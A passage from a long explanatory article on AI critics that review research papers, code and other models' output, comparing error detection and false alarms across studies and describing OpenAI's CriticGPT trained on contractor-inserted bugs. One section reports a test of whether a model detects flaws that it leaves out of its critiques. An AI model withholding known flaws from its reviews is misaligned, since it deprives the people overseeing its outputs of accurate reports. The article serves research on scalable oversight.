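The difference in reliability between general and mathematical flags explains why the structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false positives on machine-learning papers but raised their share of all its flags. The prompt roughly halved the number of general flags, which are rarely wrong. If a critic raises 100 general flags, 3 of them wrong, and 12 mathematical flags, 6 of them wrong, then 9 of its 112 flags are wrong, or 8%. If it drops half the general flags, including one or two of the wrong ones, about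 8 of the remaining 62 are wrong, or 13%. The paper's author has fewer false claims to deal with but also loses many accurate flags. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of those were nitpicks.

The three prompts gave GPT-5.5 quite different balances between finding errors and raising false alarms.

| Prompt for GPT-5.5 | Errors found, astrophysics | Wrong-flag share, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Wrong-flag share, machine learning |
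|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Checklist of 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| Structured, nearly 6,000 words | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

In astrophysics, the checklist led the model to look for more errors, and the detailed instructions then made it more careful about what it reported. A test of detection alone would have favoured the checklist there.

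These false-positive rates are less certain than the detection rates because the judges had no list of known errors to consult. The models that judged general flags often disagreed, with correlations between their verdicts of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they looked for an inserted error. No human checked these verdicts. Models generally find it hard to assess a reviewer's claim. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes a test on 150 claims from real reviews in which the best system chose the correct label from four options 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

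The figures for mathematics are further weakened because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical flags. Of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics, only 7 appeared in this module's section of the review. The module may therefore not be reliable enough to decide which reported errors are false, and it could be biased towards Skepthical.

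### Whether faulty reasoning changes a review

A reviewer might mention an error and still recommend the paper, or fail to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether faulty reasoning affects the review as a whole. They used a language model to map how the findings, conclusions and results of 133 papers depend on each other, then broke one of these links. One edit changed a claim that a method beats certain earlier systems to say that it beats all existing models. Another lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 but left the conclusion drawn from it unchanged. Human annotators judged that about 90% of a sample of these edits made the paper unsound.

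For comparison, the researchers made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British or moving tables to the end. They then measured changes in the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. For all the automatic reviewers tested, the faulty versions had no significantly greater effect than the harmless ones. Of the two reviewers trained on past reviews, one ranked first in sensitivity to the faults and the other ninth out of twelve, though the differences between reviewers were tiny.

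To check their method, Dycke and Gurevych built a simulated reviewer that always noticed the fault. It paraphrased the review of the original paper, added a comment about the error and lowered the score, and the test detected the change easily. But the AI reviewers being tested wrote a new review for each version. Even after harmless edits, the overlap between the points in the old and new reviews ranged from 27% to 57%, depending on the reviewer. With that much variation, the test could miss an occasional comment about the inserted fault, so the result is better evidence that faulty reasoning rarely changed the verdict than that the reviewers never noticed it.

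The models were also older, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. In the later experiment, GPT-5.5 found about two thirds of the general issues with a one-sentence prompt, although those issues included typos as well as contradictions and overstated claims. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of overall verdicts with the newer models. A human who reads the whole report can act on a single correct comment, but a conference that relied on automatic scores would miss any error that didn't affect the score.

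### Errors in published papers

Inserted errors may differ from the ones scientists make, so *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) looked for errors already present in 2,500 published machine-learning papers. One instance of GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, and a second checked each one and removed those it considered false positives, much like the second verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

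The researchers then divided among themselves 60 papers with at least one potentially serious flag and checked all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. In one case, they constructed a counterexample to a published theorem. In another, a paper described 500 optimization steps in the text but 1,000 in a table. The researchers judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader. The other 177 were minor, and some readers would call many of them nitpicks.

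Many of the 53 false positives came from the way the system read the page. When the conversion from image to text dropped a square root sign, the critic objected to a formula that was correct in the paper. The system also lost the indentation of a short algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. One false positive came from a surface cue. The critic rejected another paper's use of the letter Z because other authors normally use different letters for that quantity, even though the paper clearly defined the notation.

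Mathematics accounted for 54% of the mistakes reported in the 2,500 papers. If it accounted for a similar share of the 316 flags, at most about 31% of the mathematical flags were wrong, even assuming that every false positive was mathematical. That is less than half the 67% that Zubeldia and colleagues measured in mathematics. GPT-5's second check may have removed many bad flags, but the difference could also arise because humans judged the flags in one study and a software module judged them in the other.

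To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If this recall and the precision of 83% applied to the whole collection, the average paper would contain six or seven objective mistakes. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured precision on papers with a potentially serious flag and recall on errors they had written themselves. They also report that the average number of mistakes flagged per paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These flags are unconfirmed, so part of the increase could be false positives if newer papers are harder for the system to read.

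The papers' own authors did not confirm any of these errors. By contrast, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, the SPOT benchmark contains 91 errors in 83 papers that the authors acknowledged and that can be detected from the paper alone. Dycke and Gurevych cite SPOT as evidence that automatic reviewers miss obvious errors. The benchmark can measure recall on real mistakes, but only those that the authors were willing to admit.

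### Reviews at a real conference

AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, gave every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, ran code to test calculations and searched the web for related work. It then criticized and revised its own draft. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

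The organizers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, who rated the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But respondents also rated them 0.38 points higher for overemphasizing minor issues and 0.22 points higher for containing technical errors of their own. Participation was voluntary, and the ratings measure opinions of the reviews, not the number of errors found. An author may well be impressed by a long list of specific objections before checking them all.

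Of the reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

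## When one model reviews another's work

The AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly judged work by people, but critics also review text and code written by other models. Sometimes the author and the reviewer are built on the same model, as with a code reviewer at OpenAI. Such a reviewer should know the same tools and conventions as the author, so it should make fewer mistaken objections. But if the author learned a wrong rule in training, the reviewer probably learned it too.

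### Models checking their own answers

An early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2024), found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (Tyen and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty to finding mistakes rather than fixing them.

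*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models are worse at judging their own work than someone else's by putting the same error either in the model's own output or in the user's text. Models often corrected the error in the user's text but not in their own, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the error was the same in both places.

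Later models do better in some respects. Gan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often notice and fix mistakes as they work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested twelve recent models on medical physics calculations, and five named the first wrong step in more than 98% of the faulty worksheets. However, a program wrote those worksheets, so the result doesn't show whether the blind spot has gone.

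### The same model or a different one

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude had inserted five errors into each piece, including a false fact, a contradiction and a missing function. Four of the ten review conditions used Claude as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request that had produced the work. Every condition included three reviews of each piece, for a total of 900 reviews.

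A program matched the flags to the inserted errors by location and keywords. In the last four rows of the table, the reviewer saw only the finished work.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the conversation where it wrote the work | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, asked to check again in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, in a new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |
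| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Song compared the F1 score of every other condition with that of Claude in a new conversation. The only significant difference was that Claude scored lower when asked to check again. An earlier report by Song had found that a new conversation helped, but the advantage was no longer significant after an audit removed one set of reviews of doubtful origin. The remaining Claude reviews can't be checked against the model's original output either.

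The true share of wrong flags may be higher or lower than the roughly 70% that the low precision suggests. Claude presumably made some errors of its own while writing, and the program counted a correct report of any of these as a false positive. The program could also credit a flag that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). Other combinations of the same reviews gave 45% to 57% for the mixed pair and 30% to 43% for two Claude reviews. The mixed pair may have found more only because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer than Claude. On the 29 pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76,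 which is not a significant difference.

The two models found somewhat different errors. On average, 52% of the errors found across two reviews by Claude appeared in both, compared with 46% for one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4. When one model checks a proof repeatedly, its checks overlap in the same way. In Song's reanalysis of older data on answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, using a second reviewer from a different model family made no detectable difference to the number of errors found.

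Sharing the author's training may help more with code than with prose. On code, 46.9% of Claude's flags in a new conversation matched an inserted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's, even though GPT-5.4 had also seen the original request. On the tutorials, every condition with a different model had a higher F1 than every condition with Claude. Song suggests that Claude recognises its own programming habits, while another model brings different expectations to a document. The study used only ten pieces of each kind, so this is a conjecture.

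The experiment also leaves out the errors most likely to survive self-review. Claude inserted the 150 errors on purpose, so it presumably knew they were wrong. If it had believed a false statement when writing a tutorial, a second session would probably have believed it too, but that statement would not have been among the 150.

### Reporting that real tools do not exist

A model reviewing another model's work can flag something as an error just because it doesn't appear in the reviewer's training data. If a tutorial uses a command introduced after that data ends, the reviewer can't tell from its training data alone whether the command is new or invented, and may report that it doesn't exist.

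Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false positives from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models (9.4%) to the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in Claude's work did not exist. If this attribution is right, more than 90% of the false positives had some other cause, so a reviewer with the same knowledge as Claude would still raise most of them.

The figure is uncertain because Song sorted the flags by keyword and did not validate the results. Some of the 136 may not be false positives. Models sometimes invent features, and if Claude had invented one, the reviewer would have been right to object, but the scoring would have counted the flag as wrong because it didn't match an inserted error. Looking up each disputed feature would settle many of these cases and would also help a critic that relied on outdated knowledge.

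### Severity labels as a filter

Reviewers labelled each flag critical, major or minor, and a busy reader might look only at the critical and major ones. In reviews by the other models, 70.0% of the correct flags were labelled critical or major, but so were 54.7% of the false positives. The next table, calculated from Song's counts, shows the effect of discarding every flag marked minor.

| Reviewer | Correct flags kept | Precision, all flags | Precision, major and critical only |
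|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 70.0% | 27.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude | 54.5% | 25.3% | 39.5% |

For the other models, the filter would remove 30% of the correct flags and raise precision by only about five percentage points. Claude's labels separate correct flags from false positives better, but filtering by them would remove nearly half of its correct flags. These figures may somewhat understate the labels' usefulness, since a flag on a serious but unlisted defect in the original work counts as a false positive here.

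A severity label shows how much a problem would matter if it were real, so even an invented security flaw can reasonably be labeled critical. To filter out false positives, a reader needs an estimate of whether the problem exists, which the second verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is meant to provide.

### Does a critic flag whatever differs from its own answer?

The obvious way to check a colleague's result is to redo the calculation and compare. If critics do this, their false alarms should come from their own calculation errors. Nusrat could test this because MedPhysBench turns each scenario into several tasks. In one, the model does the calculation itself. In another, it gets the same inputs and a fictional colleague's result, and decides whether to accept it. A program produces these results, and half of them are wrong.

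The five strongest checkers flagged at least 96.7% of the wrong results and at most 4% of the right ones. Most of the errors were large, and a crude rule that flagged unusual values without calculating anything would have caught 37% of them. For the seven weaker checkers, Nusrat simulated the simple strategy of flagging a colleague's result if it differed from the model's own answer by more than the allowed tolerance, or if the model had given no answer. The table compares the simulation's false-alarm rate with the model's actual rate. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how closely the simulation and the model agreed on which correct results to flag. It is 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

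| Model | Actual false-alarm rate | Simulated rate | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.0% | 12.7% | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.7% | 26.0% | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.7% | 36.0% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.3% | 69.3% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 20.7% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.7% | 19.3% | −0.03 |

The account fits the first five models fairly well but fails for the last two. Mistral Large 3 flagged more than four times as many correct results as its own errors would explain. It also flagged 67% of the correct worksheets when it could see every step, so it seems to flag most of what it checks.

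Even for the first five, the match could have another cause. A model may have trouble with one kind of calculation, and so both get it wrong and flag other people's answers to it, without comparing those answers with its own. Nusrat looked within each kind of calculation but found too few mixed cases to tell.

The corrections the models proposed are also ambiguous. In 11 of its 16 false alarms, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the value it had reached in its own calculation. gpt-oss-120b did so in only 4 of 37. But a model that recalculates may make a different mistake each time. When gpt-oss-120b took the test again, it got 58 of the same calculations wrong again and repeated its earlier wrong value in only 7 of them. All the corrections in these two models' false alarms were wrong, so accepting any of them would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

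### When the critic makes the same mistake

Nusrat also tested one error in more detail: leaving out the inverse-square correction. A radiation beam weakens with the square of the distance from its source, and in these problems the machine's output is specified at one distance while the treatment point lies at another. Without the correction, the machine setting is 3.0% to 6.5% too high. Six models worked on 20 versions of the problem, both doing the calculation and checking a colleague's. The table gives counts out of 20.

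| Model | Own calculation correct | Faulty worksheets accepted | Wrong results accepted | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 18 | 8 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When reviewing, it accepted every result that had the same mistake and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the uncorrected value. One wrong rule therefore produced both false negatives and false positives. A second review by the same model would probably have confirmed the mistake.

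Knowing the right method did not always prevent the error. Claude Opus 5.5 did all 20 calculations correctly but sometimes left out the correction when it checked a bare result. GPT-6 Luna usually applied the correction in its own calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that omitted it. These figures don't show how common such failures are, because Nusrat chose this error after seeing several models miss it in the main test.

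GPT-6 Luna caught nine of the omissions when it saw only the result, but just four when it saw the worksheet. All the numbers in a faulty worksheet follow from its formulas, but the dose formula lacks the correction, and the step that should calculate it is missing. A critic that only redoes the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, so it has to check separately whether each formula suits the problem.

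### Checking only within the author's framing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found the same habit in critics of programs and puzzle answers. One model answered programming problems or puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The same model then acted as critic, reading the answer and either agreeing or disagreeing with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

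The paper reverses the labels, so a wrong answer that the critic approved counts as a "false positive". The table shows recall and false-alarm rates calculated from the published shares.

| Author and critic | Task | Wrong answers flagged (recall) | Correct answers flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 73% | 5% |
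| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 63% | 16% |

All five critics were more likely to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. Elasky and colleagues attribute most of the misses to what they call frame inheritance, in which the critic adopts the author's rule or way of dividing up the problem and checks the answer against that instead of the task. A language model, Claude Opus, reviewed the critics' reasoning and found this pattern in 85% to 100% of the misses it examined.

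The judges, too, accepted rules without testing them on every worked example. In one puzzle, the author explained that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, approved the answer because it matched this description, but 165 cells were wrong. The rule failed on one of the worked examples, where the bottom-right quarter was not a copy of the input, but the judge never tried it there.

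The percentages for frame inheritance are weaker evidence than the example. Claude Opus labelled the reasoning after being told whether each verdict was right, and nobody has checked its labels. Almost any approval of a wrong answer could be described afterwards as accepting the author's framing. In the programming experiments, critics were also instructed to agree with any reasonable solution, which may explain some of the misses.

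Experiments that changed what the judge could read provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the puzzle and the answer, it wrongly approved 16.0% of all answers and wrongly rejected 21.0%. When it also read the author's defence, it wrongly approved 27.7% and wrongly rejected 2.5%. The defence helped it recognise correct answers but made wrong ones more convincing. Nusrat found a similar trade-off with gpt-oss-20b. Showing it a colleague's worksheet, instead of only the result, cut its false-alarm rate from 38.7% to 5.3% but lowered its recall from 96.0% to 82.0%.

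An independent objection can restore some of a reviewer's lost scepticism. When Claude Opus 4.5 read a critic's case as well as the author's, it wrongly approved 18.5% of the answers and wrongly rejected 0.8%. The critic and the author were the same model, so a fresh look at the answer helped even without different training. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement.

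Critics objected to correct answers less often on puzzles than on programs, probably because a false rule can be quickly checked against a puzzle's worked examples. A false account of what a program does is harder to spot without running the program. In one case, a Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the line it had left out, the critic repeated the trace.

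The judge also has to check the objection. Adding a critic brought no clear improvement when gpt-oss-20B was the judge. Among the correct verdicts that Claude Opus examined, this judge had done its own checking in 82% when it read only the author's case, but in 31% when it also read the critic's. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

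## CriticGPT: training a critic on inserted bugs

Most critics that review other models' work are general-purpose models prompted for the task. In 2024 OpenAI trained one specifically for it. CriticGPT reads a programming request and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the passages it considers faulty and comments on each. The paper on it, by McAleese and colleagues, is probably the fullest published account of using human judgements to train a model to write critiques. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same saved version of GPT-4, so they presumably shared some misconceptions.

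There is no answer key for a written review of a program, so people have to judge it. To do that well, they need to know what is wrong with the program. OpenAI therefore had the judges insert the bug themselves.

### An earlier critic for summaries

The method grew out of earlier OpenAI research on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected human critiques of model-written summaries and trained language models to imitate the critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

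To test whether the critiques were useful, the researchers asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Labellers who saw eight critiques from the model listed about 50% more faults than those who saw none. The labellers might have been accepting bad objections, so the researchers also used summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded it. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Precision hardly fell, since the people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when labellers had the critiques and 73% when they didn't.

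Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it does not report. They trained the same models to say yes or no when asked whether a summary had any flaw. They then had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's yes-or-no score, and the second used the severity of the faults in its written critiques, once a person had confirmed that the critiques were valid. If choosing by the score gives better answers than choosing by the critiques, the model may detect problems that it leaves out of its critiques.

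The yes-or-no score did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the gap on summaries did not appear to shrink in larger models. However, the score may have reflected a writing style that tends to go with weaker summaries, rather than knowledge of a particular flaw. The critiques also had an advantage, because the check removed invalid ones.

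CriticGPT's developers found that written critiques sometimes did better than a classifier's yes-or-no verdict. On the 10% of cases where their largest classifier for detecting altered code was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model that gives a poor yes-or-no verdict may therefore still be able to find the problem.

### From an inserted bug to a trained critic

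The hidden flaws in the summaries served only as a test. McAleese and colleagues made inserted errors part of the training:

1. A contractor takes Python code that ChatGPT wrote for a real request, adds a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor makes it harder to spot.
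3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor scores each for whether it found the bug and whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, then ranks them for overall quality.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
5. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

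In the paper's example, a user wants a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's code creates n separate empty lists. The contractor replaces it with `[[]] * n`, which creates a single empty list and refers to it n times. If n is 3, both results print as three empty lists, so the bug is easy to miss. But if the user adds a number to the first list, the number appears in all three. The existing critic flags only the function's name, as "not very descriptive", so the bug passes the check.

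A critic could catch this bug by working out what the code does or by recognising a familiar mistake. The expression `[0] * n` looks almost the same but is harmless, because a program can't change the number 0 in place, only replace it. A critic that relied on appearance might flag both. McAleese and colleagues did not test the critic on matched pairs like this, so their results show how often it found bugs but not which method it used.

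The three-try check can pass bugs that a critic often finds. A bug passes if the critic misses it at least once, so a bug that the critic has a 50% chance of finding on each independent try passes 88% of the time. Even a bug with a 90% chance of being found on each try passes 27% of the time. The researchers did not strictly enforce the check, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both people and models to find. They also gave the contractors a newer critic twice during the project, so that the bugs would stay hard to find as the models improved.

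The published token counts imply about 7,300 programs with inserted bugs and 5,700 unaltered ones. The paper describes the altered programs as the large majority of the training data, but by these estimates they make up only about 56% of the programs.

### Why the raters needed a known bug

It is understandable that raters disagreed when they had no known bug to refer to, because many programs require knowledge of a particular library, and a rater who hasn't found the bug may prefer whichever critique is better written. Suppose that raters who know the bug pick the better of two critiques 90% of the time, and raters who don't know it do so 60% of the time. Two raters who know the bug would then agree on 82% of pairs, and two who don't would agree on 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If a reward model were trained on the ratings made without a known bug, the worse critique would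 be marked as better in 40% of its examples.

McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on ratings of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated judge based on GPT-4. The researchers suspect inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. Another likely cause is that many unaltered programs have no serious bug, so a critic seldom learns to find one from their ratings.

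A description of the inserted bug lets a rater check whether a critique found it, but doesn't help the rater judge the critique's other claims about the program. Training could therefore reward finding the inserted bugs more reliably than it could penalise invented problems. This may help explain why CriticGPT still invented problems at a rate the paper calls "quite high", even though it invented fewer than ChatGPT.

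The paper includes a review that shows how hard such claims can be to judge. CriticGPT reviews a short program that encrypts and decrypts a message, and correctly objects that the program throws away the tag needed to detect tampering. It also warns that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment is invented but not which one. It is probably the one about the name, since the name CriticGPT recommends belongs to a separate edition of the library. A rater couldn't tell this from the program alone and would have to look it up.

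### A bonus for each highlighted passage

After reinforcement learning, the critic tended to write short, cautious reviews. The researchers added a search that produces longer ones without further training. It forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting a passage from the program, and generates four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, adds another quoted passage to each, and generates four continuations for each. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, 4 from the first round and 8 from each of the others.

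The search then selects the critique with the highest value of

reward + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

The next table applies this formula to three critiques with invented reward scores. The bold figure in each column marks the winner.

| Critique | Reward | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 0.2 | Total, bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Four passages | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
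| Six passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | **3.0** |

With no bonus, the search chooses the short critique, which is more likely to miss a real bug. With a large bonus, it chooses the longest one, even though the reward model gives it a low score. The bonus is the same for a correct flag and an invented one, so only the reward score counts against false positives. A developer can adjust the balance between missed bugs and false positives by changing the size of the bonus.

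McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which highlighted an average of two, three, four and five passages. Settings with more highlights missed fewer bugs but invented more. The researchers used the four-passage setting for most of their results, and say they don't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. When they applied the same search and reward model to ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more complete but never as precise as those from CriticGPT's more cautious settings. Training the critic therefore improved precision beyond what selecting among ChatGPT's critiques could achieve.

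### Comparisons with paid reviewers

The researchers compared the critic with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the reviews. They had a description of the known bug but did not know the source of each review.

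On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to the paper's abstract. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. Both figures are correct, because the two results happen to be almost identical.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the former |
|---|---|
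| CriticGPT and an unaided person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT and an unaided person | 60.4% |

These percentages count a tie as half a win. They measure raters' overall preference, based on accuracy, completeness and brevity together, so they don't mean that CriticGPT found 63% of the bugs, or that it found more bugs in 63% of the programs. OpenAI's post says that people with CriticGPT "outperform" those without it 60% of the time, but this figure also measures another trainer's preference.

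On inserted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, though the paper shows the rates only in a chart. Contractors had chosen the bugs partly because an earlier critic sometimes missed them, which should have made the test harder for the models, but CriticGPT had trained on thousands of other bugs inserted in the same way. A rough extrapolation suggests that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much initial training computation to match the detection rate CriticGPT reaches on these bugs without the search.

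McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and then because they lacked specialist knowledge and the bugs were difficult. The researchers acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models. Comparing the models with the reviewers OpenAI actually employed is the right way to decide whether to give those reviewers a critic, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare with expert programmers.

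Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but still far more than the human contractors. Raters scored whether a critique contained at least one such problem, not what share of its comments were wrong, so longer critiques were at a disadvantage. If 15% of comments described invented bugs, a critique with two comments would have a 28% chance of containing at least one, and a critique with four would have a 48% chance. Length alone could therefore explain part of the gap between people and models.

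Every program in these two tests also had a known bug, so the tests couldn't measure how often CriticGPT flags sound programs.

### People and critic together

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Their final reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone. At a similar level of completeness, they had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews at any setting of the bonus.

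This may be because the contractors often deleted the critic's comments or left them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own. Deleting a wrong comment raises precision, but a person who mostly deletes comments reports few bugs that the critic missed. The combined review should therefore have about the same recall as the critic alone, which is roughly what the researchers found.

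The contractors also failed to catch some wrong comments. OpenAI says trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. Starting from a filled-in review might make people less likely to search the program themselves, although the experiment did not test this separately.

### Errors in answers rated flawless

The researchers also ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged the problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise, second raters without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

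The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the second raters appear to have judged "flawless" answers whether or not they were flagged. If the critic flagged 10% of the answers, its flags would have revealed serious problems in 2.4% of the whole set, fewer than the second raters found. If it flagged half, the figure would be 12%. The two methods would find problems at the same rate if the critic flagged 25%, but the paper doesn't give the share it flagged. SiliconANGLE (2024) overlooked this distinction and reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" datasets.

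The reviewers had also read an argument that the answer was faulty, which may have persuaded some of them to lower their ratings. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters, one with the critiques and one without, and check the disputed claims independently.

Even so, the experiment shows that the critic could find errors that a person had missed, and in material unlike its training data. It also gives a rough idea of the critic's precision. For about three quarters of the flagged answers, the reviewer did not confirm a serious problem, though some critiques may have identified minor ones. Reviewing first the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores raised the share with real problems and lowered the share with invented ones. The reward model could therefore help filter flags as well as train the critic.

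### How inserted bugs differ from natural ones

Training on inserted bugs taught the critic to look mainly for the kinds of bugs that contractors insert. Without the search, CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attribute partly to its greater caution and partly to the smaller amount of computation used to train it. With the search, CriticGPT's critiques became more complete than ChatGPT's.

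The training still helped with natural bugs. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on ordinary ChatGPT data for about as long as the critic. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than this version. Learning from inserted bugs can evidently make a critic better at finding the mistakes models really make, but it helps less with kinds of mistakes that contractors seldom insert.

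A rater had already noticed every natural bug in these tests, so the set includes none that people had missed. Inserted bugs can't substitute for those, because they don't test whether CriticGPT shares the misconceptions behind ChatGPT's own mistakes.

Another experiment came closer to testing natural bugs that people find hard. McAleese and colleagues collected ChatGPT's solutions to difficult competition problems and used test programs to determine which were correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution from each pair, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many solutions to each problem to obtain suitable pairs but only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs that remained. A stronger critic might do better, but the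 result shows that a critic that finds more inserted bugs won't necessarily help people judge difficult code.

### Short programs and consistent biases

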